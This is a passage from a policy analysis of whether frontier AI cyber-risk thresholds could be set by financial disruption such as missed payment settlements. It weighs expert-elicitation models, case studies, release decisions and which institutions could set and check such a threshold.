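Collecting the inputs took a lot of work. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to provide 50 sets of estimates for one kind of attack, ransomware against small companies, and revise them after a group discussion. For the other eight kinds of attack, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert reviewed the results.

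With the best AI available in autumn 2025, estimated harm rose in seven of the nine models, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs. Harm appeared to fall for espionage and for ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But the simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages, so the fall may not be real.

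The number of attempts per attacker was never the main reason for a change in harm. The simulated experts cited limited infrastructure and the risk of getting caught, which again suggests that attacks could become cheaper without becoming much more common.

SaferAI was able to compare the two groups on ransomware against small companies. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences grow when the estimates are multiplied together, and in some cases the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was more than ten times the simulated one. For example, if someone guesses each of the four factors a third too low, the total is only a fifth of the true figure.

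The human experts also disagreed, especially about quantities, and their disagreement grew as they considered more capable AI. One gave an estimate that was a third of the figure for a world without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of capability. SaferAI calls its results illustrative and advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

None of the models covers an attack that stops a payment from settling, which also limits their use for a finance-based threshold. Those that include banks group them with hospitals and technology companies as targets for theft, extortion and attempts to overload websites. The two models of attacks on infrastructure cover industrial control systems.

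The formula also handles clusters of failures poorly. Because it calculates an average, it gives the same result for ten separate outages as for one simultaneous outage at ten firms, if the damage per firm is the same. SaferAI acknowledges that its method handles rare catastrophes badly and that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount. Setting a threshold based on a systemic event would require that kind of probability.

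The benchmarks are also out of date. The highest capability level in these risk models is reliably completing every benchmark task. Mythos Preview had essentially reached that level on Cybench by spring 2026, so the factors tied to Cybench would have the same values for any stronger AI.

### Severity first, likelihood second

The most serious objection to a finance-based threshold is that its best evidence covers only what happens after an attack succeeds. The Fedwire and Canadian simulations assume a successful attack. The ESRB describes three scenarios for attacks that use frontier AI, ranging from local losses to full systemic disruption, and states that they do not imply any likelihood. A developer could therefore know exactly how much damage an outage would do without knowing whether its model makes one more likely.

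A supporter of the proposal can reply that choosing the event and estimating its likelihood do not need the same method. Economists and regulators could first choose the event, such as a failure to complete critical payments by the end of the day. Security experts could then judge how much a given model changes the likelihood of that event. SaferAI cites nuclear power as a precedent for relying on expert judgement.

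This reply is partly convincing. Choosing the event first would ensure that experts were estimating the same thing, which a phrase like "severe scale" does not, but it would not make them agree. If their estimates of the event's likelihood differed a hundredfold, so would their estimates of expected harm, however precisely economists had measured its severity.

Expert estimates would also be less reliable here than in SaferAI's study. Experts in that study disagreed widely about ransomware against small companies, even though it is common and they know a lot about it. They have far less evidence about attacks that stop a major bank's payments for a day. SaferAI notes that an attack that does not yet happen has a baseline of zero, which makes it hard to justify any particular number once AI is available. Uplift can't be calculated as a ratio in that case, because it would mean dividing by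 zero.

Even if no expert could defend a particular probability, experts might still agree that one model makes a payment outage more likely than another does, or that a capability threshold is far too high. Such judgments may be enough to check existing thresholds, but not to replace them with a numerical limit on the likelihood of disruption, because a developer would then have to decide whether a single model was above or below that limit.

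### When banks' defences change

Even a perfect estimate would go out of date whenever banks' defences changed. Jackson and colleagues make their sample threshold depend on defences. A model can cross it by helping attackers outpace defence, which they measure by how easily defenders can prevent attacks and recover from them.

Regular updating is a strength of Bayesian networks when they are used for monitoring. It is more awkward for decisions about release, because a developer cannot take back a downloadable model if banks later fall behind on their software updates and the estimated risk rises above the limit.

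Regulators could hold defences fixed in every assessment, just as they could hold market conditions fixed. SaferAI's models come close to this by leaving out any new steps that defenders take in response to AI, on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. Holding defences fixed makes AI models easier to compare, but the result is no longer the actual likelihood of disruption, and the two may differ more the longer the reference level stays the same.

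Assuming a fixed level of defence would also ignore some of the good that developers can do. Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview, which helped them close flaws before attackers could use a similar model. This did not change the model's test scores, but it may have reduced the harm that attackers could do with the model. An assessment based on defences from before the early access began would leave out any such reduction.

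## Whether financial disruption is the right harm to measure against

A missed settlement deadline is a good measure of danger to the payment system because it is easier to define and record than most of the harm a cyberattack can do. But an attacker could close a hospital, steal $6 billion or read a government's files without delaying any payment between banks, so missed deadlines are a poor measure of danger in general. The finance proposal's third premise, that financial disruption is a good measure of severe harm, therefore holds only if other rules cover harm outside finance.

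### What the measure does well

A developer that measured harm by financial disruption would not have to define an unacceptable outcome itself, since authorities such as the Bank of England have already decided how late critical payments may settle. Financial disruption can also be verified. Payment records are so precise that Afonso and colleagues could compare what 15 large banks had sent and received for every minute of the day, and after an attack, an operator could list the payments that missed the deadline. The harm from closing a hospital is much harder to establish, because investigators would have to work out which patients would have recovered with earlier treatment.

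Payments also matter to almost everyone. *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat* (Tronco, 2026) describes how an attack could delay wages, interrupt rent and mortgage payments, and leave businesses unable to pay suppliers. The article cites a December survey of 25 central banks. Over 70% of them thought that losing their country's biggest payment provider for a day would be a critical or significant threat to financial stability, and 92% said that ways to pay offline were unavailable or limited. When ransomware hit the US payment processor BridgePay in February, some shops and local governments could take only cash.

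The survey shows how seriously central banks take a payments outage, but not how they would rank it against a failure of the power or water supply. Giesecke+Devrient, one of the two organisations behind the survey, sells payment technology.

A financial measure may also give some warning about other sectors, because banks use much of the same technology. *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (Banco de España, 2026) describes how AI could lead to waves of attacks on technologies that finance shares with other sectors. A recent example is PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026) reports that researchers used AI models to find two decade-old flaws in PHP, and that attackers were exploiting them within days.

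If a model can break into a large bank through software that hospitals also use, it can probably break into hospitals. But a model that can break into hospitals may still fail against a large bank, and it would then look safe if measured by financial disruption.

### Grave harm that leaves payments intact

In October 2026, the University of New Mexico Health System had to divert ambulances because of a cybersecurity incident. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026) reports that the health system told people to stay away from its main hospital and cancelled appointments at more than 30 clinics. Whatever caused the incident, it shows the kind of harm that a financial threshold would miss, because a hospital can turn away patients while banks continue to settle payments on time.

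A threshold based on financial disruption would also miss the theft of state secrets. In November, news emerged that hackers had broken into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud computing platform. *After the 'Black October' hacking spree, another wave of cyberattacks* (Ma, 2026) explains that the hackers' level of access could in theory reveal whether military aircraft were ready to fly. The actual damage seems to have been smaller, as *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (SecurityWeek, 2026) reports that the breach did not affect classified or mission-critical systems. A separate breach at US intelligence agencies did not reach classified systems either, according to *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A deeper intrusion could do grave damage to national security without affecting payments.

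A payments measure can miss even serious harm to banks. In one of the ESRB's three hypothetical scenarios, foreign intelligence services use frontier models to spy on large EU banks and financial authorities. Within three months, the spies have a lasting presence in most of these institutions. The banks notice oddities in their systems but dismiss them as noise, and the spies pass on commercial secrets that help foreign competitors for years. The financial system operates normally throughout. Settlement deadlines would not register this harm because they measure availability and, less directly, integrity, but not confidentiality.

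The other main objection is that a financial threshold could trigger too late, because finance is probably better defended than many sectors. Banco de España notes that EU law requires financial firms to keep critical services running, and that the largest banks undergo tests in which specialists imitate sophisticated attackers. These rules do not prove that the defences work, and comparable data across sectors are scarce. Defences also vary within finance, since smaller institutions have less money and fewer specialists.

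But if large banks are harder to attack, models will become dangerous to other targets first. Suppose a model could close a hospital once it can do tasks that take an expert 10 hours, and could stop a large bank's payments once it can do tasks that take 40. These figures are invented, but AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of task models could manage was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, models would be able to close the hospital a little over nine months before they could stop the bank's payments. A threshold set at the ability to stop the bank's payments would require no new safeguards during those months.

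A supporter might answer that a developer could act before an attack on a bank is likely, as soon as its model adds even a tiny amount to the chance of a missed settlement. But the threshold would then depend on estimates of very small probabilities, which are the hardest to defend.

Defining the harm as a systemic event would lengthen the delay. Banco de España considers isolated cyber incidents unlikely to have significant implications for financial stability. It argues that attacks could set off a systemic flight of funds only if they were simultaneous, severe and prolonged, and hit several banks or a widely used provider. A model could help criminals ruin many individual firms long before it could help anyone carry out attacks on that scale.

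### Why the dollar figures do not share a scale

Laws and company frameworks express severe harm in dollars, and so do most payment statistics, but the figures count different things and aren't directly comparable. The table uses estimates that the ESRB cites for the cost of the CrowdStrike failure. The Binance figure comes from The Korea Times' *What to know about the $6.3 bil. hack on Binance* (2026).

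| Figure | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| California's law | $1 billion | Property damage or losses in one incident |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Damage to the economy |
| CrowdStrike failure, 2024 | Over $5 billion | Cost to the 500 largest US companies |
| Theft from Binance, 2026 | About $6.3 billion | Assets taken, including some later frozen |
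| ICBC brokerage, 2023 | $9 billion | A temporary debt |
| Fedwire simulation, first day | $122 billion | Money needed to restore banks' usual reserves |
| Fedwire, late 2025 | $4.5 trillion a day | Payments settled |

Averaged over 24 hours, $1 billion passes through Fedwire about every 19 seconds. If the full value of every delayed payment counted as damage, almost any interruption would exceed California's $1 billion figure.

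Counting only the interest lost through delay gives a very different answer. At an annual rate of 4%, the value of payments that would have to arrive one day late to cost $1 billion in interest is

$1 billion ÷ (0.04 ÷ 365) ≈ $9.1 trillion

That is about two days of Fedwire traffic. The same legal limit could therefore correspond to 19 seconds or two days of payments, depending on what counts as damage. More than a year of Fedwire traffic would have to arrive a day late to cause $200 billion in lost interest, which is at the low end of OpenAI's range.

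Neither method gives the true cost, because the first counts delayed payments as lost and the second leaves out what the payments were meant to buy.

The official limits also imply different exchange rates between deaths and money. Each treats a number of deaths and a sum of money as alternatives, so dividing the money by the deaths gives a rough rate. California's 50 deaths or $1 billion implies $20 million per death, while xAI's 100 deaths or $1 billion implies $10 million. OpenAI's thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars, implies something like $100 million per person. The drafters probably did not intend these rates, but anyone who wanted to compare a closed hospital with a missed settlement would have to choose one, and payment statistics do not record deaths.

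It would be better to define a financial threshold using a measure that payment authorities already use, such as whether critical payments settle by the end of the day. An evaluator could then determine whether payments met the deadline without estimating the financial cost of a delay. The disadvantage is that nobody could use the result to judge whether the disruption was worse than another kind of harm, such as a week without clean water.

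### Trying the measure on four cases

The table applies three kinds of threshold to four cases. The thresholds are based on missed deadlines for critical payments between banks, losses of $1 billion in a single incident, and general hacking skill. Each entry assumes that a model made the harm possible.

| Case | Missed settlement | $1 billion loss | General skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from a crypto-asset firm | No | Yes, if large enough | Probably |
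| Slow loss of trust in small institutions | No | Only if losses are added together | Perhaps not |
| Power or telecoms failure | Only if large-value payments stop | Yes, if long and widespread | Yes, if it covers critical infrastructure |
| Weaknesses in widely used cryptography | Not so far | Not so far | Depends on the wording |

### Theft from crypto-asset firms

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The Korea Times reports that most of the money left within about 20 minutes. Binance worked with partners to freeze roughly $3 billion and said it would cover its users' losses. TRM, a blockchain analysis firm, blamed North Korean hackers, while Binance and US officials said they were still investigating. It is unclear what part, if any, AI played.

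The $6.3 billion theft from Binance was about four times as large as the previous record for a cryptocurrency theft, $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. *World's biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Binance suspended withdrawals and that cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. Yet a threshold for missed settlements would not count the theft, because the assets moved on blockchains and not through the accounts that banks hold at a central bank. A wider definition of finance could include it, but the developer would then need a tolerance for theft as well as one for late payments.

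The theft would easily exceed a $1 billion limit, even after subtracting the frozen assets. Meta's scenario of a break-in at a well-protected company is probably the closest match among the skill thresholds, since Binance initially identified an engineer's laptop as a possible way in. Tests that have a model steal from smart contracts might not have given much warning, because they measure whether a model can exploit a flaw in a program that holds money, whereas these thieves appear to have broken into the company that controlled it.

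### Slowly eroding trust in small institutions

In the mildest of the ESRB's hypothetical scenarios, criminals use frontier models to carry out many small attacks on smaller banks, crypto-asset firms and other financial companies with weak security. Most banks lose little, but authorities have to wind up or restructure one. Some crypto-asset firms go bankrupt. Customers of small banks then move their deposits to large ones, and rating agencies downgrade the small banks, which raises their borrowing costs.

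The scenario is invented, but some evidence supports the mechanism. Banco de España cites a study by Gogolin, Lim and Vallascas that links cyberattacks on small banks to deposit withdrawals. It also notes that customers may move to banks that only seem safer.

A settlement threshold would not register any of this. When customers leave a small bank, their money moves through the payment system, so the damage is partly made up of payments that settle correctly and on time. A limit on losses from a single incident might also miss it. Forty thefts of $30 million add up to $1.2 billion, but no single theft comes close to the limit.

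General skill thresholds could also fail here. OpenAI's High level refers to reasonably hardened targets, but the criminals in this scenario choose weak ones, so a model below the threshold might be good enough for them. An authority could try to detect the erosion by tracking deposits and borrowing costs at small banks, but those also change with interest rates and the economy. It might take months to separate the effect of cyberattacks, and longer to connect the attacks to a particular model.

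### A power or telecoms failure that stops payments

Payments need electricity and working networks, so an attacker could stop them without attacking a bank. Thiffault (2026) reports in *Estonia readies banks for infrastructure attacks, deputy says* that the Baltic countries are strengthening their payment systems against power and telecoms outages.

Whether a financial threshold covers an attack on the power grid depends on how the developer defines the threshold. A grid attack that makes banks miss the settlement deadline would count if the definition includes any missed settlement, whatever its cause, but not if it includes only attacks on financial institutions. The broader definition is better, but it requires evaluators to understand power grids as well as banks.

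Even the broader definition could miss a serious outage. Suppose a region's shops, homes and phone masts lose power while the large-value payment system and the main banks run on generators. Banks could settle everything they owe one another by the evening, but people in the region could not buy food by card. A threshold for retail payments would cover the card failure, but losing heating, water pumps and hospital equipment would probably matter more.

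General thresholds suit an attack on the power grid better than financial ones do. Microsoft's High level includes attacks on critical infrastructure, and AISI already tests models on a simulated industrial control system. These measures address the attack directly, so no one has to estimate its effect on banks first.

### Weaknesses in widely used cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models in recent months, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics. According to the joint statement, they are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which the US standards agency NIST designed to resist quantum computers.

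The companies had told the US government about the discoveries, and its agencies responded publicly on 2 December. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Urge Post-Quantum Shift as AI Advances Affect Cryptography* (2026), the agencies said that the discoveries affect some systems in use but that they had found no immediate, widespread threat. They urged organisations to adopt the newer standards faster. Eight technology companies backed the guidance the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

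PYMNTS's *AI Math Breakthroughs Put Bank Encryption on Notice* (2026) explains that online banking and card payments rely on mathematical problems that take computers too long to solve. On 2 December, the Bank of England told lenders to adopt post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026).

The announcement does not report any missed payments, and outsiders have little basis for estimating the chance of one because the companies are withholding their methods and did not say which cryptography is affected. Press coverage on 6 December did not make the estimate easier. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the announcement as a strong sign that no cryptographic disaster is imminent.

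A settlement threshold could also miss harm that begins long before any payment fails. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency says adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. If they later decrypt those messages, confidentiality will be lost, but the banks involved may never miss a settlement deadline.

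General thresholds do not fit perfectly either. Most of them describe finding and exploiting flaws in software, which a vendor can fix with an update. A weakness in the mathematics affects every program that relies on it, and fixing it means replacing the method. OpenAI's Critical level, which includes devising new kinds of attack, might apply. Although the joint statement does not mention any threshold, the companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and began adding safeguards to stop models from helping to develop such attacks.

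### Separate measures for several sectors

One alternative is to give each important sector its own measure and require safeguards if a model exceeds the limit for any of them. The measure for payments could still be a missed settlement deadline. For hospitals it might be the number of hours without emergency care, and for power and water the number of households without supply for more than a day. This would avoid having to express deaths and hospital closures in dollars or late payments.

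In the ESRB's most severe scenario, a hostile state obtains a frontier model, and intelligence analysts expect the state to attack the defence industry, energy, and water and sanitation plants. Instead, it attacks payment, clearing and settlement systems while spreading false information to cause panic, then leaks the model so that criminals can join in. A financial threshold would fit this attack but would have missed the ones the analysts expected. The same model could have been used for either, so a developer that measures only one sector is guessing which sector an attacker will target.

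Separate measures have costs, however. Each needs its own estimate of how test results translate into harm, and that translation is already the weakest part of the finance proposal. More measures also mean more false alarms. If five measures each had a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

In practice the errors would overlap, because the estimates would rely on many of the same tests. That would reduce the number of false alarms, but the five measures would also provide much less information than five independent ones.

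Some harms would still not belong to any one sector. The harm from espionage has no obvious unit of measurement, and a weakness in cryptography could affect all the sectors at once without yet disrupting any of them. Such cases would require keeping a general threshold.

Sector measures are more useful for setting a general threshold than for replacing it. Experts in each sector could judge how skilled a model would have to be to cause severe harm there, and the developer could set its threshold below the lowest of those levels. If models just under the threshold could close hospitals, the threshold would be too high, even if none of them could delay a large payment.

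## Who could set and check a finance-based threshold

No single institution has everything needed to set a finance-based threshold and check new models against it. AI developers have the models, central banks have the payment records, and neither has much authority over the other. The finance proposal's fourth premise, that someone can set and check such a threshold in time, therefore depends on several bodies working together. Financial authorities published many warnings about frontier AI in 2026, but none of the main warnings included a threshold at which a developer should hold back a model. The authorities mostly told banks and payment systems to fix flaws and recover faster.

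### What financial authorities asked for

In May, the UK's FCA, Bank of England and Treasury told firms' boards to learn enough about frontier AI to set strategy, and to account for the threat in their spending plans. Their *joint statement on frontier AI models and cyber resilience* also mentions the extra exposure from old systems that suppliers no longer support.

The ESRB's board used stronger language, rating systemic cyber risk "elevated" in March and "severe" in June, according to *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System* (2026), a notice from Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA. In its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), the board told operators of payment and settlement systems to review their defences thoroughly, and told supervisors to make sure those systems are adequately protected.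 As for the models, it mainly wanted the EU to get timely access to new ones. The warning defines frontier models by their capability, as those "capable of materially affecting offensive or defensive cyber operations", without a number or any reference to payments.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee came closer to listing the components of a threshold. According to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026), the committee thought the effect on financial stability would depend on how fast models improve, how far their abilities spread to malicious actors, and how quickly firms adapt. But its requests were mainly about how firms adapt. It wanted them to find and fix flaws faster, and it questioned whether they could still recover well enough from the most destructive attacks.

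Adrian and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund recommend that authorities add "emerging AI capability thresholds" to the indicators they watch for systemic risk, because a more capable model could sharply reduce the time defenders have to respond. A central bank could use such an indicator to decide when to worry about its banks, but the indicator would not establish when a developer should hold back a model. For the models, they recommend robust safety evaluations that are easier to compare across countries, and they describe the current governance of frontier AI as largely voluntary and led by developers.

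The most concrete idea about testing comes from the Bank for International Settlements. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that authorities could encourage operators of systemic infrastructures to take part in testing new models in advance. They mention this in only half a sentence and do not explain who would run the tests or what should happen if a model performed worryingly well.

In September, Crisanto and colleagues reviewed how authorities in 11 jurisdictions had responded to Mythos. Most of the authorities were telling firms to apply existing rules faster and more thoroughly, rather than writing new rules for AI. Only one response in the review concerned the release of models. In July, the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for stronger international coordination on testing models before they are released.

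Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. In a letter to G20 finance ministers on 31 August, he asked governments to support safe and responsible model release as a priority (FSB, 2026). He complained that many jurisdictions "do not have the protocols in place" to manage the development and release of advanced models (The National, 2026). A month later he called for rigorous testing (Ingham, 2026, *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*) and for a way to switch AI off (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

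The authorities want someone to test models before release, but they have not said what result should block a release. This is only weak evidence against a finance-based threshold, because they may regard thresholds for models as someone else's job. A central bank can order a bank to improve its defences but has no similar power over an AI company, and the FSB has promised only to look for steps within its mandate and expertise.

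### How companies and the US government decided on releases

Crisanto and colleagues also give a dated account of the main release decisions between April and July 2026.

| Date | Decision | Stated reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic offers Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing | Attackers could use its skill at finding flaws as easily as defenders could |
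| 7 May | OpenAI extends its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme to GPT-5.5 and offers GPT-5.5-Cyber to selected defenders | Verified defenders should meet fewer refusals |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected defenders | Fable 5 has safeguards against cyber misuse |
| 12 June | A US export control leads Anthropic to cut off foreign users of both models | Someone might get round the safeguards and use Fable 5 to find flaws |
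| 26 June | OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners | OpenAI has told the US government who they are |
| 1 July | The US government lifts the export control | Anthropic has added a safeguard against the problem |

Anthropic at first kept its strongest model from the public. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to everyone in April, and it used its trusted access scheme to check users' identities and decide who could get more help with security work. It intended GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse fewer legitimate security tasks than the public model, but not to be much more capable.

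None of the reasons that Crisanto and colleagues report refers to payments, settlement or financial losses. Financial firms were involved as users. JPMorgan Chase was one of Glasswing's first partners, and Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, joined later. During the export control, the US Commerce Secretary let 100 vetted US organisations, including banks, use Mythos 5 on the grounds that adequate safeguards were in place. Officials and developers may well have had payments in mind when they chose whom to admit, but they could admit a bank as a defender without estimating what would happen to it if attackers had the model.

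The export control also shows how a restriction can hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Anthropic extended Glasswing to organisations in several EU countries on 2 June, and they lost access ten days later. The ESRB describes the programme as effectively halted at that point and reports that Anthropic suspended the affected models for all customers to comply. Australia's banking regulator now lists "sovereign access" among the risks of frontier AI, meaning the risk that a decision in one country takes away a tool that banks in another rely on.

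If a model crossed a finance-based threshold and its developer withdrew it from everyone, banks would lose a way of finding their own flaws. Authorities disagree about restricting access. Bailey's (2026) *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* calls some restriction an important part of managing the risk, while the ESRB warns that giving access only to certain institutions or countries would fragment the EU's financial market. Anyone setting a threshold would have to decide who keeps access to models that cross it, and that decision could matter as much to banks as the threshold itself.

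### Power, models and data

The table compares four kinds of institution that might set or check the threshold.

| Institution | Legal power over releases | Access to models | Access to confidential payment data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Decide on their own releases, within the law | Complete, from the start of development | None as a matter of course |
| AI security institutes | Test and advise | Early access to many frontier models, sometimes without safeguards | None of their own |
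| EU AI Office | Helps enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Limited so far, with more testing capacity planned for 2027 | None of its own |
| Central banks | Over banks and payment systems, not AI developers | By arrangement with developers | Extensive, for the systems they run or oversee |

Of the four, only a developer can check a model before anyone else has seen it and stop the release the same day. It could estimate severity from published work such as the Fedwire simulations. But it would be judging its own product, with money at stake, and outsiders would struggle to check a verdict that a model was safe for payments. In the United States, a 2026 executive order favours cooperation with industry over mandatory licences or clearance before release. The export control shows that the government can still act within days. But it was a crude way to enforce a financial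 threshold, because it sorted users by nationality rather than by what they might do to a payment system.

AI security institutes are probably best placed to do the testing. AISI has already tested models with their safeguards switched off, and the Bank of England draws on AISI's expertise. But a test result alone does not stop a release. If tests of Kimi K3, the downloadable Chinese model, had produced a worrying result, AISI and its US counterpart could have done little except warn people.

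The EU has the widest legal reach on paper. The ESRB explains that the AI Act applies to any general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever its developer is based, and to models whose output people use in the EU. Models that the Act classifies as posing systemic risk face further requirements, and the European Commission can classify a model this way. The Act's definition of "systemic risk" depends on a model's capabilities and covers much more than finance. The ESRB still sees the interpretation and enforcement of the Act as possible ways to address its concerns, but it does not suggest a financial criterion.

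EU law can do little about attackers outside the EU. If the Commission kept a dangerous model off the EU market, a criminal elsewhere could still use it against a bank in Frankfurt, and the bank could not use the same model to defend itself. The AI Office will also need time to develop its expertise. OpenAI planned to give it access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, but the Commission's own capacity for cyber evaluation is not due until 2027.

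Central banks hold information that the others lack. The New York Fed's researchers could build their model only because they had records of individual Fedwire payments. Supervisors also know a good deal about each bank's defences, though Bailey told Parliament that the Bank of England could not publish what it knows about individual firms' preparedness. The Bank is gaining influence over technology companies because the UK is introducing a regime for suppliers that are critical to finance. The Treasury chooses which suppliers the regime covers. The regime concerns whether a supplier can keep serving its customers, so it would not obviously cover a model that criminals use to attack those customers.

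A central bank would also have mixed motives, because it supervises the banks' defences. If it declared a model too dangerous for the payment system, it would be admitting that those banks were not ready. It might hesitate to admit that, or it might find it easier to blame the model than to press the banks to improve.

### Sharing the work

Several institutions could divide the task. A central bank could choose which harm to prevent, such as missing the end-of-day deadline for critical payments, and estimate how large an attack would have to be to cause it. A security institute could judge how skilled a model must be to carry out such an attack, and test new models for that skill. The developer, or a regulator with power over it, would then act on the result.

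Some of the contacts already exist. In May, banks, regulators, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre discussed frontier AI through the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which the Bank of England runs jointly with the trade association UK Finance. The suggestion by Aldasoro and colleagues would also fit here. Operators know their own systems, so they could judge whether taking control of a simulated network would bring an attacker close to being able to stop settlement.

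Supervisors might also supply some of the missing evidence about how well attacks succeed against real defences. UK Finance reports that the Bank of England is considering AI scenarios for the exercises in which specialists imitate attackers, with an emphasis on disruption at many firms at once and on shorter response times. If the specialists used frontier models, the results would be better evidence about attacks on a defended bank than any of AISI's ranges can provide, but they would come from a small number of banks, all of which had agreed to the exercise.

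Central banks that shared the work and followed the same method could still disagree about whether a model is too dangerous, because payment systems differ in their rules and in how much money banks keep in reserve, as the American and Canadian simulations showed. A developer that sells worldwide would then have to obey the stricter verdict everywhere or release the model in only some countries, and the second option would do little to keep it from attackers. This is a good reason to involve the FSB or a similar body, even though it has no authority over developers.

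### Stress tests take a year

The Bank of England's current cyber stress test runs from April 2026 to summer 2027. In less than twelve weeks from 7 April, Anthropic and OpenAI announced new models five times. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 50 days after GPT-5.5-Cyber, and at that pace it would release about seven more models during a one-year test.

Models also improve in the meantime. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of task they can manage would grow over the 15 months from April 2026 to July 2027 by a factor of

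2^(15/4.7) ≈ 9

A stress test designed around the attackers of April 2026 would therefore report on a threat that had changed a great deal.

Authorities can carry out reviews more quickly if they settle for judgement. The Financial Policy Committee meets every quarter and based its June assessment on three indicative scenarios for how the risk might develop. The ESRB has also promised to reassess frontier AI every quarter. But a quarter is longer than 50 days, and firms need time to respond to the authorities' decisions. In July the European Central Bank published a letter asking the largest euro area banks to submit plans by 31 October for dealing with the threat. Eight weeks into that period, OpenAI released Astra, the first model it had judged Critical.

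A better solution is to separate the economic analysis from the testing of each model. The effect of a missed deadline on the banking system changes slowly, so economists could study it once a year. Security experts could translate the result into a level of skill, and testers would then check each new model only against that level. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest range took 15.4 hours, so a dozen parallel runs might finish within a few days.

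This works only while the tests stay hard enough. That range took five months to build, and models solved it on first use. Adrian and colleagues see the same problem with benchmarks in general. A financial threshold based on such a test would need a new test almost at once, and building one takes longer than the usual gap between model releases.

Developers can gain some time by releasing a model in stages. Crisanto and colleagues report that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI suggested combining pre-release tests with gradual deployment, close monitoring and the ability to pause or reverse the rollout. Authorities could use the weeks of limited access to finish their assessment. This approach does not work for downloadable models.

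### Open models follow within months

If open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, a threshold that holds back a closed model only delays the danger. Bailey's letter treats the spread of these abilities as a matter of time and notes that open models have far weaker safeguards. The ESRB expects malicious actors to get comparable models eventually, whether by theft, leaks, open release or building their own. With that lag, an authority that began a one-year study when a closed model came out would finish five to eight months after attackers could download something similar.

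The delay is still worth having if defenders use it well. Anthropic reported in the spring that more than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unfixed. By 22 May the company had listed 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software alone. To deal with all of them within four to seven months, maintainers would have to check and fix roughly 110 to 190 a day. Many will turn out to be harmless, and one fix may protect thousands of firms, but a few months still seems tight.

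A financial threshold might therefore do more good by alerting defenders than by blocking release. When a model crossed it, the developer could be required to notify the central bank, give payment operators early access, and wait a set number of weeks before a wider release. Operators would use those weeks to fix flaws in the software they share. Anthropic did much of this voluntarily through Project Glasswing, without a financial threshold, but it alone decided who would take part and for how long.

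A rule for closed models would also leave a gap if developers of open models did not follow it. Bailey argues in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* that no country can seal itself off from these risks, so the Bank of England wants countries to coordinate testing before models spread more widely. Unless the countries where open models are developed agree to a strict threshold, defenders elsewhere could be left waiting for permission to use a closed model while attackers download its nearest open equivalent. Adrian and colleagues likewise conclude that policymakers cannot rely on containing the models and must strengthen banks' safeguards.

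### What to keep secret

A precise financial threshold could help attackers, because an authority would have to justify it by explaining which kinds of failure delay the most payments and how much skill it would take to cause each one.

Some of the information is not sensitive. The Bank of England has already published its end-of-day tolerance for critical payments, and AISI publishes how models perform on its cyber ranges. Publishing the reasoning that connects the two would be dangerous, because an authority would have to describe particular weaknesses in particular systems.

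The authorities' 2026 reports do not discuss this problem for AI thresholds, but financial researchers and regulators have dealt with similar ones. Bailey gave Parliament the Bank's sector-wide assessment but left out what the Bank knew about individual firms. Kotidis and Schreft studied a real attack in detail without naming the service provider or giving the date. An authority could likewise publish the harm it wants to prevent and the test that models must take, and share the reasoning that connects them only with evaluators who have security clearance.

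Publishing only the test and the pass mark would protect the payment system, but it would remove much of the proposal's appeal, because outsiders could no longer challenge the assumptions behind the threshold. They would have roughly the same information as they do now. A second central bank or a parliamentary committee could review the reasoning in private, but independent researchers, who have found many of the faults in existing thresholds, could not.

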